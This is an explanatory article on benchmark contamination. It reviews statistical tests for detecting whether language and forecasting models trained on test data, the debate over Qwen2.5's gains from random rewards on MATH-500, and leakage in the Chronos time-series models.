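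The best of 58 models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions, although people did better on the most severe version of one. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have become better at handling unexpected pictures, and not only because they have seen more kinds of distortion. They didn't search the models' training data for the new distortions, but LAION's pictures were less similar to the new distortions than to the older ones.

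Exposure still made a large difference. One model, trained on a larger version of LAION and then on ImageNet, classified 45.2% of the mosaics correctly, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. After extra training on pictures with the six distortions, it reached 80.6%. Its accuracy on pictures with the stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. But the pictures underneath were ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the test measures how well models cope with damage to a familiar kind of picture, which may be a different skill from recognising objects in an unfamiliar style of drawing.

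## Statistical tests for models whose training data is secret

The Tübingen group could retrain CLIP because LAION is public. Outsiders can't retrain most language models or search their training data, so they depend on what the developers report. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked at the flagship models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Four developers had released their training data, and five others had published figures for how much their training data overlapped with the tests. The other 21 reported benchmark scores without releasing the data or any overlap figures.

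Zhang and colleagues' main example is GPT-4. OpenAI had reported no contamination in its results on programming problems from Codeforces, yet GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones. Ten problems is a tiny sample, and the recent ones may have been harder, but difficulty alone hardly explains a fall from 100% to zero. They still count GPT-4 among the nine models with adequate disclosure, because they checked only whether a developer had published an analysis, not how good it was.

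There seems to be no count newer than the one from 2024. Some developers now report more. NVIDIA, for example, had published no analysis for its model in that count but has since described its checks on Nemotron 3.5. Still, *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) states that the training data of most models is unknown. Access to the models has also become a problem. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies serve the strongest models through interfaces that reveal few or none of the token probabilities that most membership tests need.

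### Surprising words

The simplest test uses the model's average loss on a text of *N* tokens:

average loss = −(1/*N*) × sum of log *p*(token given the tokens before it)

A low loss suggests exposure, but plain, predictable prose has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith et al., 2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, which uses only the tokens in a text to which the model assigned the lowest probability. A text the model wasn't trained on usually contains a few words with very low probability, such as a rare name, and training on the text should raise their probability.

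Min-K% Prob = average log *p* over the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probability

Shi and colleagues set *k* to 20, so the score for a ten-token sentence uses only two tokens. If the model gives those two probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, the score is −5.8. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.1, the score is −2.0, which suggests exposure.

"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" tests Min-K% Prob on 394 Wikipedia pages about events created before 2017, which the models had very probably trained on, and 394 created after the start of 2023, which the models could not have seen. Averaged over five models, Min-K% Prob reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for average loss.

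### Memory or date?

The two sets of pages differ in content as well as exposure. The newer pages mention people and events that did not exist when the models were trained, so an older model would assign them low probability even if it had seen neither set.

In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They trained a simple classifier to separate "exposed" from "unexposed" texts by the words they contain, without using a language model. On six datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests, this classifier often did better than the published tests. The tests may still have detected some memory of the training data, but their scores aren't evidence of it, since a classifier with no access to the model can score just as well.

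*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) removed the difference in date by comparing training and held-out texts from the same parts of the Pile. On two of those parts, the AUROC of Min-K% Prob fell to about 0.4, slightly worse than guessing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such failures. A model typically trains on each document only once, in an enormous corpus, which may leave little trace. Held-out documents also share many phrases with the training documents, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

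The date problem affects practical conclusions too. To set a threshold for GPT-3, Shi and colleagues used 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. They then tested excerpts from 100 copyrighted books in the Pile. In nearly 90% of the books, the method flagged more than half of the excerpts. Those books may well have been in GPT-3's training data, but a threshold chosen this way could also flag an older book that was not.

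### The order of the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid comparing different texts. They compare a benchmark with shuffled copies of itself. If the order of the questions in the published file is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. A model that has memorised the file does. The auditor shuffles the questions *m* times and calculates:

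*p* = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If the model assigns none of 99 shuffles a higher probability than the published order, *p* is 1/100. An unexposed model has a 1% chance of a result that low. An auditor who flags a model only when *p* is at most 0.05 will therefore wrongly flag at most 5% of unexposed models, however easy or old-fashioned the questions are. The other tests in this section offer no comparable guarantee against false positives caused by differences in date or style.

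This basic version needs a huge number of shuffles to produce a very small *p*. The researchers' faster version divides the file into blocks, measures how much more probability the model assigns to each block's published order than to its shuffled orders on average, and tests whether the difference is consistently positive. The faster version's guarantee is approximate.

To check the test, Oren and colleagues trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten benchmarks. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared ten or more times. Their slides give a detection rate of about half for benchmarks with two to four copies. The missed copies may have little effect on scores, since a handful of copies barely helped the similarly sized model in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment. Larger models may gain more from each copy, but they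 may also remember the order of a benchmark's examples better.

The guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. For example, any model may assign a higher probability to a file sorted by topic than to shuffled versions of it, even if it never saw the file in training. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU had a non-arbitrary order and left them out. They also ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical literature, as an unexposed control. Across the public models and benchmarks they tried, the clearest sign of exposure was for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions (*p* = 0.001). They caution that one such result among so many comparisons is borderline.

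The test is also designed to detect only copies of the file in its published order, so it can miss shuffled copies, reworded questions, and questions scattered across many web pages.

### Examples that help or hurt

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) also compares a model with itself. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) measures how confidently the model predicts an item, first without context and then after another item from the same dataset.

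CoDeC score = share of items on which the added example lowers the model's confidence

Adding an example from an unfamiliar dataset to the prompt usually helps the model because it reveals the format and vocabulary. An example from a familiar dataset adds little and can disrupt what the model has memorised. In CoDeC, a score above 80% is treated as a warning sign. CoDeC separated whole datasets in the training data from newer ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K%. Lau and colleagues also found a gap, 0.961 against 0.599.

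In both studies the unseen datasets were newer than the training data, so date could again have helped distinguish them. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a change of topic can't easily explain why a relevant example would make predictions worse. That is a reasonable argument that CoDeC detects familiarity, but it doesn't show that the model has seen the particular items. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions left out of the training. CoDeC is therefore better at finding domain exposure than item exposure, and the researchers say that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the corpus.

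### 335 detection problems

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tests three methods on 25 models whose exposure to particular datasets was known. The models were four sizes of Pythia, three of OLMo 2, seven medical models and eleven Polish ones. In most cases, the task was to determine whether a model had trained on one particular part of a dataset, such as its official training questions or its test questions. Auditors need to tell these parts apart because developers often train openly on a benchmark's training questions.

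Besides CoDeC, two methods that pool weak signals from many texts have been tested. LLM Dataset Inference, from the paper of that name, compares the suspect texts with a reference set known to be absent from the model's training data. It uses half of the data to learn how to combine several membership scores, including perplexity and Min-K%, and the other half to test whether the combined score rates the suspect texts as more likely to be training data than the reference texts. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for auditors who have no such reference set. It trains a small language model to generate one in the style of the suspect texts, then tries to correct for the remaining differences between real and generated text.

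The three methods solved 201 of the 335 problems, or 60%. That sounds better than guessing, but most of the correct answers were "not exposed". Going by the labels in the study's tables, a detector that gave this answer every time would have solved 220:

| Method | Problems solved | Solved by always answering "not exposed" |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 96 |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 96 |
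| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 28 |
| All | 201 of 335 | 220 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to CoDeC, because the study counts its inconclusive scores, between 60% and 80%, as failures. And a detector that never flags contamination is useless, however many problems it solves. But the table shows that the 60% result is not evidence of skill.

LLM Dataset Inference did well when its reference set matched the suspect texts. On random splits of four parts of the Pile, it solved 28 of 32 problems and raised no false alarms. It was much less reliable with benchmarks, where the natural reference set is the benchmark's own test questions. It correctly flagged GSM8K's training questions in all three OLMo 2 models, but it also flagged those of MMLU and DROP, which the models had not trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues think the likely reason is that the training and test questions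 differ in style, difficulty or construction, which can mislead the method just as a difference in date can.

The Polish models give an even clearer example, because the method flagged the data from the last stage of training, alignment, in all five base models, which had not yet gone through that stage. Something about those texts evidently made them look familiar compared with the reference set. Across the study, 14 of the method's 37 alarms were false, and it missed 25 of 48 real exposures. The misses included the training questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, in all seven medical models.

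Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed mainly because benchmarks are too small to train its text generator well. When the generator learned from 2,000 documents, a classifier could distinguish its text from real text with an AUROC of about 0.8 to 0.9. That difference hid any sign of memorization. On posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, the method was wrong every time. It flagged the held-out posts for all four Pythia models and the training posts for none. With a generator trained on nearly all the available data, it got all eight Hacker News cases right, and its correct answers on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. An auditor with a benchmark of a thousand questions doesn't have enough data to train such a generator.

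CoDeC gave high scores to both the training and the held-out portions of the Pile, as expected of a method that detects familiarity with a kind of text. Its scores also varied with model size. For GSM8K's training questions, the score was 86% for the smallest OLMo 2 model, 56% for the middle one and 17% for the largest. All three had trained on those questions, but the 80% threshold would flag only the smallest.

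The study used default settings, and careful tuning might have improved the results. It also left out the ordering test and all tests based on rewording.

### Rewritten questions

A test that needs only right and wrong answers works even on models that reveal no probabilities. For CleanScore, Opoku and Banahene paired each public benchmark question with two fresh versions that kept its facts, numbers and answer, and defined:

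public-form advantage = accuracy on the public wording − average accuracy on the fresh wordings

Since rewording can itself make a question harder, the study also included 100 newly written questions, each in three wordings, to estimate that effect. It tested five open models on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge. The advantage ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

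To find out what such a result means, Opoku and Banahene leaked questions on purpose. They fine-tuned four small models on the public wording of 100 of the GSM8K questions and left out the other 100, repeating this four times per model. Relative to the questions left out, accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 25 points in the wording used for training and by 19 points in the fresh wordings, which the models had never seen.

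A test based on rewording detects only the difference between the gains on the original and fresh wordings, about 6 points. It misses the other 19 points, which are 76% of the gain (uncertainty interval 50% to 113%). Those 19 points are also leakage, since the models gained them by seeing those particular questions. In one model, StableLM 2, the gain was slightly larger on the fresh wordings, so the test would have given a result in the wrong direction.

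On ARC-Challenge, a leak raised StableLM 2's accuracy by 49 points on the public questions and 51 points on reworded versions. The reworded versions kept the answer options word for word, so the model could still pick an answer it had memorised. When Opoku and Banahene reworded the options too, a gain of about 20 points remained.

These results weaken the case for measuring leakage by the gap between originals and paraphrases, as *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* does. Auditors also can't estimate total leakage by multiplying the visible gap by four, because the visible share varies widely, as it did between Singh's experiment and that of Schaeffer and colleagues. The CleanScore models were also small, and their exposure was concentrated in fine-tuning. In one run, OLMo 2 1B lost 34 points on the questions left out, so part of its apparent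 gain was protection from forgetting.

### When a test finds nothing

A negative result is stronger evidence against exposure when the test detects real exposure more often. If the ordering test finds nothing, the training data probably does not contain ten or more copies of the benchmark in its published order, at least for models that memorise as readily as the one in the experiment. The same result is only weak evidence against a single copy or reworded questions.

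CleanScore's main analysis puts an upper limit of about five points on the public-form advantage of one model, Phi-3-mini, on GSM8K. If only a quarter of the gain from exposure were visible, as in the leaked models, the total gain could still be as high as about 20 points. Opoku and Banahene also have a stricter rule for claiming exposure, which allows for the effect of rewording. It would detect a ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits of this size, so it could miss almost any moderate leak.

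If an auditor initially thinks exposure is as likely as not, the error rates in the reliability study imply that an alarm from LLM Dataset Inference should raise the probability to roughly 77%, and no alarm should lower it to roughly 38%. These figures pool very different problems, many of which involve several sizes of one model, so they should not be applied to a particular audit. But they suggest caution about Zarzecki and colleagues' inference, from low CoDeC scores and the absence of an alarm, that Google's Gemma 3 models probably did not train on GSM8K's training questions.

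A negative result can justify a narrow statement, such as "this model probably did not train on many ordered copies of this file", but not calling a benchmark score clean, since a model that never trained on the test items may still have trained on thousands of similar questions. Even the narrow statement needs evidence that the detector finds the same kind of exposure when researchers plant it in a comparable model, as they did with time series in the Chronos case below. A positive result can be easier to interpret, especially when a model completes a truncated test problem word for word, as in the Qwen2.5 case.

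## Qwen2.5: memorised maths problems and gains from random rewards

In 2025, researchers raised the maths scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by training them with random rewards. The same training did little for Llama models. One explanation was that Qwen2.5 had memorised the test. The main evidence came from giving models the beginning of a test problem and checking whether they could finish it word for word.

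The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program compares each one with the known result, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like those that earned a reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the checking program with other rules, including a coin toss. They trained on a separate collection of problems and tested on MATH-500, which consists of 500 problems from the MATH competition test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths, started at 49.4%:

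| Rule for giving a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| The answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| The answer is in a box, as instructed | 13.8 |

Even randomly rewarding one answer in a thousand eventually worked about as well as randomly rewarding half of them. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing from random rewards, and some got worse.

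Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so whatever raised Qwen's score must already have been in the model. It may have been memorised answers, in which case the gain is leakage. Or it may have been mathematical ability that Qwen often failed to use, in which case almost any training would help.

### Finishing the problem

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of each problem and had them continue it by always choosing the most probable next token. They checked whether the model reproduced the rest of the problem and whether its output contained the right answer. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

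The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text. AMC, like AIME, is an American competition.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

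AIME 2025 and this edition of LiveMathBench appeared after Qwen2.5, so they show how often the model can guess the end of a problem it hasn't seen. It sometimes can when the missing part is short. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen completed five of the 30 and Llama completed three. But Qwen completed 39.2% of MATH-500 problems when given only 40% of the text, which is hard to explain unless many of those problems were in its training data.

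Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly and Llama 2.4%. But this version of Llama, which had only been pre-trained, solved just 1.6% of the problems when given them in full, so we can infer very little from its low score on truncated problems. The versions trained to follow instructions are easier to compare. Llama's solved 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones, while Qwen's solved 83.6% and 31.8%. Qwen's score on truncated problems was therefore about twice Llama's.

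On LiveMathBench, Qwen correctly answered 2% of the truncated problems, but it solved only 7% of the full ones, so its score could not have dropped by much. The drop in word-for-word completion is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how hard the problems are to solve.

AIME 2024 gives the clearest sign that memory contributed to a score. Over 16 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% when given the full text and 14.2% when given only the first 40%. On AIME 2025, it averaged 6.9% with the full text and zero with the first 40%. The model could therefore get most of its AIME 2024 score without most of the problem text, although 14.2% is only about four problems.

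A completion test can also miss exposure in a model that has been post-trained. When given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the pre-trained version of Qwen3-14B, from the next generation, completed 43.6% of the problems, but the post-trained version completed 7.4%. Post-training evidently made the model less likely to recite the problems, but the earlier exposure could still be helping it to solve them.

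### Arithmetic that nobody had published

To test whether memorisation explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, in up to 20 steps. The problems are new, so no model can have memorised their answers.

The answers often have many decimal places, and a model almost never gets them exactly right. The reward for correctness therefore depended on how close the model's answer *a* was to the true answer *b*:

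reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

If the true answer is 10 and the model writes 10.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.025, or 0.725. (The actual formula adds a tiny number to |*b*| to avoid division by zero.)

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for five-step and ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When they rewarded wrong answers, performance collapsed. They concluded that these results ruled out strong mathematical ability as the explanation and pointed to contamination.

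That conclusion goes too far, because the two tests differ in more than exposure. MATH-500 contains competition problems that Qwen can often solve, while the new test requires long chains of precise calculation, which Qwen does much less well. If random rewards only bring out what a model can already do well, they should fail on the new test even if memorisation plays no part. Random rewards did bring small, unstable gains on some of the arithmetic, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the answer format. These gains faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten, as we would also expect if they depended on the model's ability. The training problems and the scoring also differed between the tests.

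A fairer comparison would use new competition problems as hard as those in MATH-500, and AIME comes closest to this. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, while on AIME 2025 the gains from all rewards except correct ones ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. This difference seems to be evidence of contamination, but the prompt format could also explain it.

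### A handicap from the chat format

Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its official chat template, which wraps each problem in markers and instructions as if it were part of a conversation. Wu and colleagues found that the template lowered the MATH-500 score of this model, which had only been pre-trained, from 72.2% to 50.6%. Training with random rewards raised the score from 49.4% to 70.8%, close to what the model scored without the template before this training.

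Changing the prompt can have much the same effect as training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao and colleagues, a meaningless prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

Most of the gain on MATH-500 therefore looks like a recovery of accuracy that the template had suppressed. It is still unclear whether the template had been suppressing memorised answers or mathematical skill. It did suppress some recall, since the model answered 20.2% of problems from 60% of the text with the template, against 53.6% without it. This may be partly because the template presents a truncated problem as a complete message, so the model replies to it instead of continuing it.

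But the template also lowered scores on tests that were too new to have been memorised. These are averages over 16 attempts per problem, from Wu and colleagues' appendix:

| Test | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.8 | 68.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.5 | 18.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.8 | 9.5 |

The template lowered the model's score proportionally more on LiveMathBench and AIME 2025 than on MATH-500, so it can't have been suppressing only memorised answers. In the table, removing the template adds about 7 points on AIME 2024 and 3 on AIME 2025. If random rewards only undid the template's effect, they would also produce a smaller gain on AIME 2025. The difference between the two years' gains is therefore weak evidence that random rewards work by releasing memorised answers. The AIME figures are also rough, because each test has only 30 problems.

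### Python and clipping

Shao and colleagues' explanation was that random rewards strengthen habits the model already has. In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and predicted the output without running it. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code.

To test whether the code mattered, they made the untrained Qwen model begin every answer by proposing to use Python. Its score rose by 15 points, while that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell by 21.6. But code can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen gained just as much on MATH-500 when they rewarded particular wrong answers but withheld the reward from any answer containing Python.

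They also report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers alone wouldn't allow. When they retold the problems as a different story, the model stopped writing code. They suspect that Qwen had seen many worked solutions in Python during pre-training. That would be domain exposure, and the resulting skill would carry over to new problems, at least those worded in a familiar way.

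It remains to explain how a coin toss can strengthen anything. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

push on an answer = (its reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive push makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With random rewards, right and wrong answers both get an average push of zero. But GRPO uses clipping, which limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability, usually to 20% above or below its old value. Shao and colleagues show that under random rewards, clipping tends to pull tokens back once they pass these limits. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 is pulled back if it rises above 0.6. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping doesn't stop it from rising. Training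 can therefore make the model even more likely to write what it was already likely to write.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped reliably. They made clipping central to their explanation in a February 2026 revision of their paper. Wu and colleagues accept the same mechanism but think it strengthens memorised answers. Clipping alone can't settle the dispute, because a model can be confident about an answer from either memory or skill.

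Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping is far too rare to matter. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. Random rewards often helped more without clipping than with it. Clipping did lower entropy, making the model's output less varied, but lower entropy did not consistently make the model more accurate.

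Chen and colleagues suggest instead that random rewards help models that are already strong. Suppose a model writes *G* answers and *n* are right. If the rewards were correct, the right answers would together receive a push, before the division by the standard deviation, of:

*n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*

With 16 answers, this amount is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards remove exactly this amount on average, and that the result varies less when nearly all the answers are right. This explains why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve, because the average push towards right answers is still zero.

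### Looking for memory inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. During this training, the model became more certain of the answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Yan and colleagues did not find this pattern in Llama or on LiveMathBench. They traced the change in Qwen mainly to layers 18 to 20, which they think trigger the recall of stored answers.

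To test this, they restored the original weights in part of those layers. On MATH-500, accuracy on the problems they considered leaked fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on other problems hardly changed. This may not show memorisation, because they counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. That would also include any problem the model had failed because of the chat template.

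The untrained model also scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 problems in this experiment, even though these were supposed to be problems it got wrong. Many of its original failures may therefore have come from chance or formatting. Yan and colleagues also treat Minerva Math as a contaminated test, but in Wu and colleagues' audit, Qwen completed only one of the 272 Minerva Math problems.

A later experiment used a classifier to detect signs of memorisation and weakened selected neurons only when the classifier found them. It found signs in 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had previously failed but now solved, and weakening the neurons made the model fail 19 of these again. It found no signs in the problems from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. These results suggest that memorisation contributed to some of the gain on MATH-500, but weakening the neurons removed only 15% of that gain.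 The rest could depend on memories stored elsewhere in the network or not involve memorisation.

### Gains on unexposed problems

Gains from random rewards on problems that a model had never seen would count against the contamination account. Chen and colleagues offer a possible example, a Llama model that had learned from the answers of a stronger reasoning model. Under random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in one run without clipping. But Chen and colleagues also report that both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of contamination on that test, so this case can't rule contamination out.

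In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who were not behind the audit, used the same completion test on Operation, a set of puzzles that define new mathematical operations. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama completed a single puzzle exactly, even when given 80% of its text. Yet random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Correct rewards raised Qwen's to 82.4%.

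Some of Qwen's gain probably came from learning to format its answers, since rewarding correct formatting alone added 10 points. *Mirage or Method?* attributes the gains to a good match between the model and the task, measured by how often at least one of the model's several attempts is right. On most of the logic tasks where the match was poor, random rewards did nothing or made the model worse.

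The newest evidence comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, who trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, then tested them on freshly generated arithmetic problems. One version came from the end of ordinary pre-training. The other had trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected, partly task-focused text, only about 0.1% more data. Using answers written by the second version, they repeated the training 16 times for each:

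| OLMo 2 version | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| 5 billion tokens later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

With answers written by the earlier version, the later version reached 80% in its best run, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. Random rewards thus have unpredictable results, and a single successful run is weak evidence of their usual effect.

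Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one of 32 runs raised a later version of the model from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never exceeded 23%. Random tokens can't teach a model to solve a particular problem or trigger recall of a memorised one, so in this case training must have changed how the model answers maths questions in general.

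Random rewards can therefore help without exposure to the test items. The OLMo result may still depend on domain exposure, because the extra 5 billion tokens could have included similar maths problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. For Qwen on MATH-500, the format explains the size of the gain better than contamination does. But the model had clearly memorised many of the problems, so neither 49% nor 71% is a reliable measure of its ability. There is no unexposed version of Qwen to compare it with, so nobody can say how much lower its score would be without the exposure.

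### What each copy does

Alibaba has not released Qwen2.5's training data, so outsiders don't know how many copies of MATH it contained. Schaeffer and colleagues controlled that number in the small models described earlier, where even one copy improved predictions of the test's text. To express how large that improvement was, they fitted a curve to the average loss on MATH's reference solutions:

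loss = *E* + *A* × compute^(−α)

*E* is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited training. It was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316 copies. Almost all the models trained on even one copy had a loss below 3.594, so in theory no amount of clean training could have matched the effect of that copy.

That conclusion shouldn't be taken literally. A loss of 3.594 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of less than 3%, and larger models almost certainly do much better on competition maths without having seen the test. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve only to small models, and it probably doesn't hold for models so much larger.

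Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the copies. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the usual amount of data without adding copies of the test. The extra text improved predictions of the test when there were few copies, but worsened them when there were many, because the test became a smaller share of the data. Extra text stopped helping at 32 copies for the smallest model and at one copy for a model with 93 million parameters.

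But the test set's share of the corpus can't be all that matters. MATH's test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so the hundred copies at which scores rose sharply made up 2% of the largest model's training data. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need more than 140,000 copies to reach the same share, which is implausible. Qwen2.5 presumably memorised MATH-500 from a much smaller share, either because larger models learn more from each copy or because the copies came late in training.

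Fine-tuning can also undo memorisation. After Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's official training problems, models that had trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set predicted it better, while those that had trained on more predicted it worse. The researchers suspect that the heavily exposed models forgot more than they learned. Something similar may have happened to Qwen3, which completed far fewer problems after post-training.

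When a model recites a memorised solution, one wrong token can throw off the rest. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time but a 400-token one only 2% of the time. In practice, each correct token also makes the next one easier to recall. Schaeffer and colleagues found that with enough copies of a solution in the training data, this effect can outweigh the accumulating risk of error, so that even very long solutions keep a reasonable chance of being reproduced in full.

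The sampling temperature matters for the same reason. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, and at one it samples tokens according to the probabilities it assigns them. For the largest models trained on 316 copies of the test, raising the temperature from zero to one cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of 400. With 1,000 copies, the overall score fell by a factor of up to 40, to the level of models that had never seen the test.

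This suggests a check that takes little compute: rerunning a test at a higher temperature to see whether the score collapses. Wu and colleagues' data on Qwen2.5-Math-7B allow a rough version of it. When they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of always taking the most probable token, the MATH-500 score fell by 5% on full problems, 15% when the model saw 60% of the text and 25% when it saw 40%. The score therefore fell more when the model had to rely more on memory. But a truncated problem can also continue in several sensible ways, so random sampling would lower those scores even for a model that had memorised nothing.

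## Chronos: rain gauges inside and outside the training data

Qwen2.5 had no unexposed control, but researchers found a partial substitute for one with Chronos, a family of forecasting models that Amazon released in 2024. Its training data includes daily records from some American rain gauges but not from others nearby, so they could compare its forecasts for the two groups. They found no sign that training on a gauge's own record had helped, and estimated that any advantage was at most about 5 to 6%.

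A forecasting foundation model predicts the next values of a series, such as a shop's daily sales, from its past values, without any training specific to that series. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) turns the values into tokens so that a network designed for language can forecast them. It divides each series by the average size of its past values and sorts the results into a fixed set of bins, each of which is a token. For example, the values 2, 0, 4 and 2 have an average of 2, so they become 1, 0, 2 and 1, and then the tokens for the bins that contain those numbers. The network predicts the next token, and repeated sampling gives a range of possible futures.

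Chronos receives no dates, so it can't look up what happened on a particular day. It could use a memorised record only by recognising the values that precede the forecast.

Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos on public datasets, artificial series, and blends (weighted averages of series from the training datasets). They reported that its zero-shot forecasts on new datasets were about as accurate as forecasts from models trained on those datasets. But Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that "zero-shot" usually means only that nobody has adjusted the model's parameters to the target series. The term doesn't specify what the model learned from beforehand, and some forecasting models retrieve similar series while making a prediction.

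### Leakage through correlated series

Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, where the training data included the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it included a correlated series from the same period, as with the DAX and the S&P 500. They cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on public transport in Madrid as evidence of indirect leakage. A model trained on bus, road and train traffic forecast metro traffic, which was absent from its training data. Its average error was 439 when the training series stopped before the test period and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it.

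Nearly all the training series in that experiment were closely related to the test data. To see whether the effect also appears with more varied data, Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 484 series. These included seven share indices but not the American S&P 500, which served as the test. One version of the index data ended in December 2019, and the other ran through December 2020, including the pandemic crash.

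Up to 1 May 2020, the model trained on the longer data had an average error of 190 index points, compared with 217 for the other model, and it did better in eight of ten runs. For the rest of the test period, the two models' average errors were almost identical. The overlapping share data made up less than 1% of all the training data.

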